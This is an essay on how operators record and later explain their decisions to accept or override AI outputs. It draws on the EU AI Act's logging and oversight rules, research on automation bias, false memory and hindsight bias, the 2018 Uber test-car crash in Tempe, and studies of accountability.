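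In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision by Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census against the unanimous advice of the Census Bureau's experts. Ross said the Justice Department had asked for the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The documents showed that his own department had worked hard to get the Justice Department, or any other willing agency, to ask. The Court voted five to four to send the decision back to him. The majority accepted that an agency may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, but wrote that the only reason Ross stated "seems to have been contrived" (quoted in LexisNexis, *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'*, 2019).

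The majority therefore allowed officials to keep quiet about some of their motives, provided that the reason they give is genuine. The judges explained that officials must give reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinise them, and that accepting contrived reasons "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise", as quoted in NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*. Scrutinising an argument about voting rights is pointless if the decision never depended on it.

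Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He expected opponents of future governments to make full use of the precedent, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by three colleagues, would have ruled against Ross even if the reason had been sincere, because the evidence indicated that the question would make the citizenship data less accurate. Breyer's approach fits the commitment view better than the majority's because he took the stated reason at face value and assessed whether it was a good one.

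A hospital could use the majority's standard to accept "Benefit outweighs risk" from a doctor who weighed the two, even if she was also in a hurry, and reject it from one who didn't. But the census case depended on an unusually rich record of how officials had sought the request, and a four-second override leaves no comparable record. An auditor could probably identify a pretence only from a pattern, such as a doctor giving the same reason for every warning, including those it can't apply to. Even then, haste would explain the pattern at least as well as dishonesty.

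### What AI rules require people to record

Employers can hold operators to their reasons only if operators have to give them. The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law on human oversight of AI, does not require operators to give reasons. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device.

*Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. An override could well qualify, although the article doesn't mention overrides. The log must identify the reviewer only if the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. In that case, the log must also show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched,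 and which input produced a match.

*Article 14*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's rule on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to interpret an output, disregard, override or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. Two people must separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article does not require overseers to record why they accepted or overrode an output.

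The other two articles are about keeping the logs. Under Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Police must document each use of after-the-fact biometric identification in the case file. Again, there is no duty to record the reviewer's reasons. If someone learns of a harmful decision a year later, even the event log may be gone, unless another law required the organisation to keep it.

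Article 86 of the same Act comes closer, because it lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the organisation, rather than the operator, owes this explanation and can write it after someone asks. Without a reason recorded at the time, nobody could tell whether the explanation was the original ground for the decision or a later substitute of the kind the court refused to accept in Ermakov. Officials may also owe reasons under ordinary administrative law, whether or not they used AI.

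The duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them shortly beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by Annex I. Lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason.

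The amendments also narrow the duties. If at least one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, further units of the same type and model are generally exempt as long as the design stays the same. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may limit the rules on logging and oversight where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

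Technical standards may eventually give more detail on what to log. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), mentions in its non-binding guide to Article 14 that a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight is still in preparation.

Guidance from the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, goes further than the Act. Its 2025 paper on human oversight mentions that operators "might also need to provide feedback or an explanation" when they reject an output. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks EU institutions whether they record and analyse all overrides, and whether they have clear evidence that every decision is traceable to its grounds and justification. Taken literally, the second question also covers acceptances. The checklist also suggests that auditors sample a fixed share of the decision logs, such as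 10%, and include different kinds of outcome. It is a self-assessment tool, and the EDPS says it is not designed as a formal compliance test.

*Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that if organisations ask for reasons only when someone disagrees with the system, disagreement may need more justification than agreement. In busy settings, it adds, this can turn a tool meant to support decisions into one that makes them. On the commitment view, the imbalance is also unfair, because only reviewers who override the system must put their names to a reason that others can attack.

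### A signature without a reason

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), issued in June for state agencies, asks the reviewer for a commitment but not for a reason. It treats human review as complete when a responsible person confirms that an output is correct, suitable for use and something she is willing to stand behind. In its example of a low-risk internal use, she should be able to say honestly before release, "If this is wrong, it's on me", and to add that she is okay with that.

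Agencies may keep a log of who reviewed what "if deemed appropriate", but often they don't need one. Sending a document or closing a support ticket can count as the approval. For higher-risk uses, the state requires a more detailed account of the risks and the review, though in its guidance it still does not ask reviewers for their reasons.

Requiring only a signature is simple and avoids collecting thousands of stock phrases. It also makes clear that "the AI wrote it" is no defence. But a signature gives a later reviewer little to examine. If a letter contains a wrong benefit amount, the approval shows who released the letter but not whether she checked the amount against the file, misread it or never looked. In the same example, reviewers need only scan the output and verify the facts that would cause harm if wrong. For repetitive work such as converting scanned pages to text, checking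 a sample may be enough, so an employee could take responsibility for pages that no human has read.

European regulators differ in emphasis on who should bear responsibility. AESIA's guide describes final responsibility for a prediction or decision as inherent to the people who interact with the system, although elsewhere it also includes the people at the company that provides the system. The EDPS warns against making the overseer a convenient scapegoat. If a controller misses a critical alert, it would have investigators ask why the system produced an unmanageable number of alerts instead of why the controller didn't act. Its checklist therefore includes a root-cause analysis after failures.

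These positions are compatible if answering for a decision differs from being to blame for it, as Duff argues. The controller can be the right person to ask what happened, and "I had three hundred alerts that hour" can be a complete answer. Oregon's wording conflates the two, because a reviewer who has already said that any error is her fault can no longer offer an explanation that would excuse her.

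### Holding people to words they did not choose

The main practical advantage of treating reasons as commitments is that an employer can enforce them without knowing what the author was thinking. If a doctor records that she will order a blood test, the hospital can send her a reminder on day three and call the patient in on day seven. It makes no difference to the patient whether the doctor made the promise thoughtfully or by reflex. When a doctor records that a patient has tolerated a drug combination, the hospital can also ask her for the evidence and correct the chart if there is none.

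The problem with this view is that operators often don't word the reasons themselves. A doctor who means to monitor her patient may have to choose "Benefit outweighs risk" because her menu offers nothing closer. A reviewer who holds her to that entry will ask how she weighed the benefit, though she never meant to claim that she had.

In his book, Scanlon distinguishes whether a person can be criticized for an act as her own from whether it is fair to make her bear its consequences. He illustrates the second question with a city that must move hazardous waste. Whether residents who are exposed to it can complain depends partly on whether the city gave them adequate warning and a real chance to stay away. The same distinction applies to recorded reasons. A doctor can fairly be asked why she clicked a misleading option, but disciplining her for its exact meaning would be much harder to justify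 if her employer wrote the menu, left out the true answer and gave her four seconds.

The legal model also fits individual operators less well than it seems to. Government departments write their own reasons, usually with lawyers and weeks to do it, and the rule against later reasons protects the people subject to their power. If a hospital applied the same rule to a nurse, the rule would protect the hospital, which is the more powerful party. Courts can also send a flawed decision back for officials to make again, which is impossible once a patient has taken a dose. Refusing to hear the nurse's later explanation would then leave her no way to answer for her decision, which is the opposite of what Duff means by responsibility. How a court or tribunal should treat such explanations is a separate matter.

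Defenders of the commitment view can reply that institutions don't have to bind people so tightly, and can let an operator write her own reason, amend it, or decline to give one. Software could keep the original entry, timestamp the correction, and record whether the outcome was known by then. "I picked the wrong item, I meant to monitor", entered ten minutes later, deserves much the same weight as an entry made at once. If she enters the same words after the patient has bled, they are still useful, but they should count as an explanation given afterwards. The English courts' distinction between clarifying a reason and replacing it would be a sensible guide.

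Many doctors would choose a "No reason given" option. Doctors at the two Saudi hospitals chose its equivalent for more than a third of their overrides. On the commitment view, this is less of a loss than it seems, because a doctor who gives no reason still has to answer for the override. The hospital knows which decisions lack a reason and can ask about a sample of them the next day. It learns less from a log full of "Benefit outweighs risk", because it can't tell which of those entries were sincere.

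Operators may not use the right to amend, however. In Marchant's first face-choosing experiment, participants left most swaps unreported, although the menu let them report one. Operators who don't notice that an entry misstates their reason will leave it uncorrected. Others will notice but keep quiet if they expect a correction to make them look guilty. The EDPS checklist includes a question about whether operators can halt a system "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences", but it has no such item for an operator who withdraws a reason or declines to give one.

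## How operators' accounts hold up in accident investigations

After an accident, investigators usually ask the operator what she saw and why she acted, regardless of the reason she recorded at the time. She no longer has to choose from a menu or hurry to the next case, so she may well give a fuller answer than the form allowed. Whether it is also more accurate depends largely on her memory. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people infer their reasons, in which case she will tend to describe what a competent operator would have noticed. If Ericsson and Simon are right, she can report what she attended to, but only what reached her long-term memory and she still remembers.

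### Remembering signs of a fire that were not there

The most relevant evidence comes from pilots who obeyed a false alarm. In a study published in 1998, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulated airliner with computerised displays. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that an engine fire has five indicators besides the message on the alerting display. During the flight, that display gave a false fire warning.

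Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

Many of the pilots may have reconciled these two facts by remembering other signs of a fire. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots justified the shutdown by citing several confirming indicators that they "remembered" but that had not been present. She calls this phantom memory and reports it from both the 1998 study and a 2001 follow-up in which pilots flew in two-person crews, so the presence of a second crew member did not prevent it.

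A pilot could give such an account for several reasons. She may never have looked at the other indicators, and later inferred that there must have been other signs because she would not shut down an engine on one message. Nisbett and Wilson described this kind of inference. Or she may have looked and misread a normal gauge as abnormal because she expected a fire. Mosier leans towards this explanation, since she describes experienced pilots as tending to see what they expect. A pilot might also remember that she checked nothing and prefer not to admit it. An investigator would want to know which happened, because the remedy may be a better display if she misread the gauge, or a different way of working with the alarm if she never read it.

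*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments with students, offers some evidence that people mostly fail to look. In one experiment, 40 students monitored a simple simulated flight with a computer that told them when to act. They knew that the computer sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges on the same screen were always right. On average, the students followed nearly four of the computer's six wrong instructions.

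Skitka then gave 70 other students the readings on paper, so they did not have to check the gauges themselves. They were told that the computer reported a fire in engine 1, that the gauges showed engine 2 failing, and how reliable each source was. Over 18 such choices, the students showed no overall preference for the computer and generally chose the more reliable source. Skitka concludes that people who follow a wrong instruction have usually not checked the alternatives, rather than checking them and trusting the computer more. That seems right for the students, though reading two percentages on paper is much easier than noticing a gauge while steering, and a trained pilot may scan her instruments differently.

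An operator who accepted an AI output without looking at the evidence can't tell an interviewer what the evidence showed. But she knows what it should have looked like, especially if she is experienced, and she describes that instead, so her account sounds like a careful check. The account is wrong because the signs she describes were absent, and it misleads about the cause of the accident by hiding how much she relied on the AI. An investigator who believed it might spend weeks looking for a sensor fault that never occurred.

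A second operator's account may not be independent of the first. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a "co-pilot" shared the monitoring but also had arithmetic problems to do. The pairs followed as many wrong instructions as the individuals. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference. Only training that described the typical errors helped, reducing the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.8 to 2.6. Two crew members who agree that the gauges confirmed an alarm may both have relied on the alarm alone, and they have probably discussed it since.

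Routine may make it easier to remember a step that was never taken. In *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes examined 1,299 reports to a voluntary American safety reporting system and found 75 in which pilots described their own memory failures. In 13 of these, the crew had landed without clearance, nearly always because they forgot to switch the radio to the tower. Crews have almost always been cleared to land by that stage of an approach, and Nowinski and colleagues suggest that pilots can confuse the present flight with memories of earlier ones. Similarly, a doctor who has checked the kidney results behind a hundred earlier warnings could wrongly remember checking them for the next one. This mechanism is plausible, but it can't be tested with these reports. Only one of the 75 involved remembering the wrong information, but a pilot with a convincing false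 memory wouldn't know she had anything to report.

People can also invent a cue that would justify their actions when no automation is involved. In *Memory and the Operational Witness*, Lorraine Hope and colleagues (2016) put 76 police officers through a staged encounter with an armed man, in pairs, with one officer responding as if on duty and the other only watching. Nearly a fifth of all the officers later reported that the man had pointed his weapon at them, although it had stayed in his waistband throughout the critical phase. The officers who had to respond also recalled fewer correct details about that phase than those who watched. This is awkward for investigators, who usually most want the account of the person who acted.

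Nobody seems to have repeated the engine-fire study with a language model, but there is reason to expect at least as much trouble with recall. The cockpit message indicated only that there was a fire. A language model's recommendation to lower a dose may also mention that the patient's creatinine has been rising. A doctor who accepts the advice may therefore have read about the evidence without opening the test results. A month later, she could easily remember the rising creatinine but forget where she had read about it. If the model made it up, she would be recalling a test result that never existed. The event log could help if it records both the model's text and whether she opened the results.

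### How the outcome changes the story

After an accident, even an operator who remembers the evidence correctly knows the outcome. *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) showed how much knowing an outcome can change people's judgment. Participants read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read only the background, while others also read a sentence giving the outcome, which differed between groups. Everyone then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been.

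Participants who didn't know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Those told that the Gurkhas won also gave higher estimates of a Gurkha victory. Participants also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage, and the outcome they had been given affected which facts they considered important.

In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as other students who didn't know it had answered. They still overestimated how predictable the outcome had been, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

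Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found a similar distortion in people's memories of their own predictions, in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975). Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of events during the trips. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember higher numbers than they had given for events they believed had happened.

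This distortion can also make an operator look worse. A nurse who accepted an AI system's low-risk score for a patient who then collapsed may recall having had a bad feeling about it. If she actually had no doubts, her statement makes it sound as if she ignored one. An entry made at the time, even a vague one, would be better evidence of what she expected.

Investigators also know the outcome. When an investigator knows that a patient bled, one clotting result stands out in a forty-page chart where every page looked equally unremarkable to the doctor. Her statement that she "glanced at the labs" then reads as an admission of fault. For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan and colleagues gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had been injured, and varied only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share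 of "appropriate care" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. This is outcome bias, in which a bad result makes the decision itself look worse, whether or not the result seems more foreseeable. In a real investigation, outcome bias and hindsight bias would usually both count against the operator.

Fischhoff found in later experiments that warning reviewers about hindsight doesn't help much. Asking them to explain how events could have turned out differently works somewhat better. An organisation could also mix the record of the accident with records of similar decisions that ended well, remove the outcomes, and ask a reviewer which decisions look careless. If the reviewer can't pick out the one that led to the accident, the operator probably couldn't have told it apart from the others either. This works for an override in a log, but hardly for an accident whose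 outcome every reviewer already knows from the news.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. She later gave several accounts of what she had been doing, and the car had extensive recording equipment. Few cases allow such a close comparison between an operator's account and the records.

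The main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Vasquez's remark to the police comes from NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), and her statement about the two phones comes from an early NTSB report.

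| What Vasquez said | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Herzberg "came out of nowhere" | Streetlights lit Herzberg's path, and nothing blocked the view of her for the last 5.6 seconds |
| She was interacting with the tablet that showed what the driving system was doing | She had last touched the tablet about 19 minutes earlier, and it had shown nothing since that needed a response |
| Her personal phone was in her purse | Her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she kept looking at the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB concluded the phone was |
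| Neither phone was in use until she called the emergency services | The same streaming records contradict this |

The cabin camera provided the most informative record. While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg one lap later. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She began her final look down six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and started to steer away 0.02 seconds before it.

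If the operator first saw Herzberg a second before the crash, "came out of nowhere" may well be an accurate description of what she experienced. It was wrong as a description of the road, and an investigator who read it that way would have looked for poor lighting or an obstruction.

Her statement about the tablet is harder to judge than it appears in the table. The tablet log could record touches but not glances, so it contradicts her claim to have been interacting with the tablet but not her earlier claim to have been monitoring it. The evidence against the earlier claim is the camera footage, which showed her looking at a place lower than the tablet. The footage didn't show the phone, so the NTSB inferred from the direction of her gaze and the streaming records that she was watching the show.

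Her lawyers later gave a different account. They said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her right knee, NHPR reports. This also conflicts with her statement that neither phone was in use. Whichever account is correct, she wasn't watching the road, which is enough to explain why she reacted so late. The difference matters more for judging her, since reading a work message is a different lapse from watching television.

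The records show that the operator's story about the tablet was wrong, but not whether she believed it. It could be another false memory. Checking the tablet was part of her job, and she had used it earlier in the trip to mark an event after the system handed her control, so she may have confused one moment with another. But she also had an obvious motive to deny using a phone, because Uber dismissed operators for it.

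#### What she could have seen

Police and NTSB investigators returned to the road four nights later to find out what an attentive operator could have seen. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood with a bicycle at points along Herzberg's path while another officer drove the car slowly towards her. The driver could see her from 637 feet away. He was expecting a pedestrian, so the test is better evidence that the road was lit well enough to see Herzberg from that distance than that an unsuspecting driver would have noticed her.

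The investigators partly allowed for this in their timing. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was then finishing a curve, where even attentive drivers rarely look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact. From there, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

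In the video from the car's forward-facing camera, the road looks much darker than investigators found it when they stood there at night. Anyone who relied on the video alone could easily have taken it as confirmation that nobody could have seen Herzberg coming.

#### What the company had done

An investigation that examined only where Vasquez was looking would have missed most of what the NTSB found. Uber's software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency it had detected, to avoid braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not use it to reduce the impact. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its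 own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Until about five months before the crash, each car carried one person to watch the road and another to note unusual events. Uber then gave both tasks to one person. Research consistently finds that people monitor reliable automation poorly, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Managers had cameras that could have caught the problem but rarely reviewed the video. When they did, over less than a year, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had recently rewarded her for good performance.

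Asking Vasquez what she was thinking that night would not have revealed most of this, because an operator's account can at best explain her own part in an accident. She could have told investigators that she worked alone, but not that the software would delay braking for a second, unless somebody had told her.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

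Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, NHPR reports. Her lawyer had asked for six months without supervision and argued that Uber shared the blame for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor said, "The defendant had one job and one job only." Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between the conflicting accounts of the phones.

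### Asking better questions

Records as detailed as Uber's are rare, so investigators often have to get what they can from the operator's memory. The best-tested method is the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s for police interviews with witnesses. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again, recall how she felt, and report everything, however trivial. He may then ask her to recount the events in a different order or from another person's position. Later versions add advice on building rapport, leaving pauses and not interrupting.

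In *Eyewitness Memory Enhancement in the Police Interview* (1985), Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues showed students films of violent crimes and had experienced officers interview them about two days later. Students gave about 41 correct facts in a cognitive interview and 29 in a standard one, with a similar number of errors in each. Memon, Meissner and Fraser pooled 25 years of research in *The Cognitive Interview* (2010) and found that cognitive interviews produced a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors.

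The cognitive interview mainly helps investigators by producing many more details, each about as trustworthy as those from a standard interview. In an earlier pooled analysis, Köhnken and colleagues (1999) calculated that about 85% of the details from cognitive interviews were correct, compared with 82% from standard ones. These experiments tested people's memory of what they had seen, which researchers could check against a film, so they don't show whether the technique helps people report their reasons accurately. A cognitive interview might help a doctor remember that a pharmacist was on the phone when she overrode a warning, but it could still be unclear whether the call was why she did it.

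The critical decision method focuses more directly on decisions. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described it in *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (1989), after interviewing experts such as fire commanders about difficult incidents. The expert first describes the incident without interruption. The interviewer then works out a timeline with her and marks the points where she could have acted differently. For each point, he asks what she saw, what she was trying to achieve and what other options she considered. Finally, he asks how the decision might have differed if the situation had changed or if someone less experienced had been in her place.

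Applying this to an AI system would separate decisions that a log tends to merge. For example, a radiologist may decide that a shadow on a scan is harmless before she notices that the AI flagged it, and later decide to leave it out of her report. A single log entry, "finding rejected", covers both decisions, but she could have had different reasons for each.

The method draws out detail. When Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used it with neonatal intensive care nurses, the nurses described many early signs of infection that the medical literature of the time did not list. That suggests they weren't just repeating their textbooks, though any sign a nurse imagined would also be missing from the literature. Researchers can't measure the method's accuracy as they did for the cognitive interview, because they have no independent record of what the expert was thinking. The method also ends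 with questions about imagined changes, a kind of question Ericsson and Simon distrusted. The answers are useful for training others, but an accident investigator should keep them separate from what the operator remembers.

Neither technique protects the interviewer from hindsight. Sidney Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), advises investigators to reconstruct how the situation developed and what the person knew at each moment. He distinguishes data that were available from data the person could have noticed, given everything else she was doing. A potassium result three screens away was available, but a doctor with four seconds and a full waiting room may not have been able to notice it. Investigators can test this by giving other doctors the same screens and workload.

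### Whether the operator should see the log first

An investigator who has a log must decide whether to show it to the operator before taking the operator's account. Police forces have argued for a decade about the same question with body-worn camera footage. Many officers want to watch their footage first, so that nobody treats an honest memory error as a lie. Critics say that an officer who has seen the footage can fit her story to it, and may no longer be able to separate what she remembers from what she watched.

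In a small study by Dawes and colleagues (2015), *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, officers went through staged encounters, wrote reports from memory, and then corrected errors and omissions after watching their body-camera footage. An operator shown her log could similarly correct the time of an alert or the order of two warnings. People often get these details wrong, but the details are rarely much help in working out their reasons.

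Experimental evidence also suggests that reviewing a recording can change a memory. In *Modifying Memory*, Peggy St. Jacques and Daniel Schacter (2013) had people tour a museum wearing a camera, then look at photographs from their own tour and from a different tour of the same museum. Photographs that closely matched their experience strengthened their memory of what they had seen. But reviving the memory also made them more likely to say they had visited stops that appeared only in the other tour's photographs. The size of the effect may not carry over, because nobody's job depended on the answers and police footage isn't normally mixed with someone else's. However, an accident file often contains material that the operator never saw.

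A recording may also replace a mistaken belief that investigators need to know about. Under American law, courts judge an officer's use of force partly by what a reasonable officer would have perceived at the time. If an officer believed that a man had drawn a gun, her belief helps to explain why she fired, even if the video shows a phone. Once she has watched the video, she may find it hard to describe how sure she was. Similarly, if a pilot wrongly remembers that the gauges confirmed a fire, her memory is poor evidence about the engine, but it is a sign that she may not have checked them.

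Rebecca Grady, Brendon Butler and Elizabeth Loftus (2016) reviewed the memory research in *What Should Happen After an Officer-Involved Shooting?* and favoured taking an initial account before the officer sees any footage. In 2014 the Police Executive Research Forum, an American association of police leaders, advised that officers should be allowed to watch the footage before giving an account. By 2023 it favoured interviewing officers in serious cases about their perceptions before they watch the footage, then letting them add to their account afterwards.

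This order would also suit AI operators. The investigator first records the operator's account from memory, then shows her the log and records her corrections separately, so that readers can tell which statements she made before seeing it. If Vasquez had seen the tablet log and the streaming records first, she would probably never have mentioned the tablet, and investigators would have lost evidence about either her memory or her candour. To be fair to operators, the investigator should explain beforehand that differences between memory and the log are expected and won't by themselves count as dishonesty. An operator who fears that any difference will be held against her has good reason to say as little as possible.

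In the second step, the operator should first watch a replay of her own screen at the original speed, and see the rest of the log only after she has commented on the replay. An AI system's log can contain information that never appeared on her screen, such as the model's confidence, its internal working or a warning that went only to the supplier. If she reads that the model was only 55% sure, she may come to believe that she sensed its uncertainty at the time.

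## Whether fear of blame makes recorded reasons less accurate

An operator who knows that someone may later hold her to her recorded reason may decide more carefully, write more defensively, or both. Doing both would improve her decision but make her record of it less accurate. The dispute over using reasons to assign responsibility is partly about the size of these effects, which seems to depend on when she gives her reason, who she expects to read it, and what she has to answer for.

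### Reasons written before and after taking a position

Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. The researchers described this person as liberal or conservative, or gave no description. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others wrote them down afterwards.

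Coders then scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. Someone who wrote only that a civilised society doesn't kill scored 1, while someone who felt that certain crimes deserve death but worried about executing the innocent scored 3.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
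| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability clearly made people's thoughts more complex when they had not yet taken a position and did not know what their audience believed. Once they had taken a position, accountability made their thoughts simpler. Taking a position did not have this effect by itself, since people who expected to stay anonymous wrote thoughts that were about as complex after taking a position as before. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that people who were both committed and accountable spent their effort thinking of reasons they were right.

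People who knew their audience's views and wrote their thoughts first tended to move towards those views. On a seven-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, they averaged about 5.5 with a liberal audience and 4.4 with a conservative one, compared with 4.8 with no audience.

Everyone in the accountable groups knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves. The groups differed only in whether they wrote before or after committing. The right-hand column therefore resembles an override menu, where a doctor knows that the hospital will keep her reason but gives it after choosing to override. If the result carries over, her entry will contain the case for overriding and leave out her doubts, though the reasons she gives could still be true.

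The comparison is limited because a simple reason can be correct, and opinions on the death penalty aren't much like judgements about a patient's kidneys. The effects were also modest, at about half a point or less on the seven-point scale.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the wider literature, found that accountability reduces some biases, leaves others unchanged and makes some worse. It helps mainly when people make mistakes through inattention and could do better by looking harder at the information they have. It can make judgments worse when the information includes irrelevant details, because people who expect questions give those details more weight in case the audience thinks they matter. A doctor who expects questions might cite every slightly abnormal result in the chart.

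According to Lerner and Tetlock, people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed person whose views they don't know. That person should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how they reached the judgement than in the judgement itself, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Few workplaces meet these conditions. Tetlock told the American magazine Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

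An override form meets few of these conditions. The doctor has already decided, and she usually knows what the hospital would like to read, because the warning includes the recommended action. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate. For doctors, the equivalent would be an entry worded like the hospital's guideline.

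### Answering for the method or for the result

An employer can hold operators accountable for how they reach a decision or for its outcome. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported in 1992 that people were less inclined to keep investing in a failing product if they expected others to judge how they decided rather than how the investment turned out. Someone who must answer for the result has a motive to keep hoping that it improves.

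Most experimental psychologists have favoured process accountability for this kind of reason, though the review chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* also points out blind spots in the research. Outcome accountability can work well when people make many similar judgements and soon learn whether they were right, as forecasters do. Doctors who override drug warnings rarely find out. Most overrides do no visible harm, so an employer who reacted only to bad outcomes would punish a few doctors for decisions that hundreds of their colleagues also made.

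Process accountability also has a weakness if the employer judges the process by reading the recorded reasons, because operators would soon learn which reasons reviewers like. A hospital that wants doctors to check kidney function would do better to look in the event log for whether they opened the result, since even a doctor who opens it only because it is logged will have the number on her screen.

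### Accountability and automation bias

Wilkins notes in a thesis on human-automation work that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people. The main exception is work by the group that ran the false fire alarm experiments.

In Skitka's experiment, the computer gave 40 students six wrong instructions and also failed to announce six events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The students missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while another 40 students, who had to watch for everything themselves, missed 0.18. Students with the computer still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

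Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a remedy in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again with students and simulated flights. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the events that the computer failed to announce, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than students who were not accountable. Making students accountable for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not have this benefit. An employer who questions operators only about slow decisions should therefore not expect them to check the AI more carefully.

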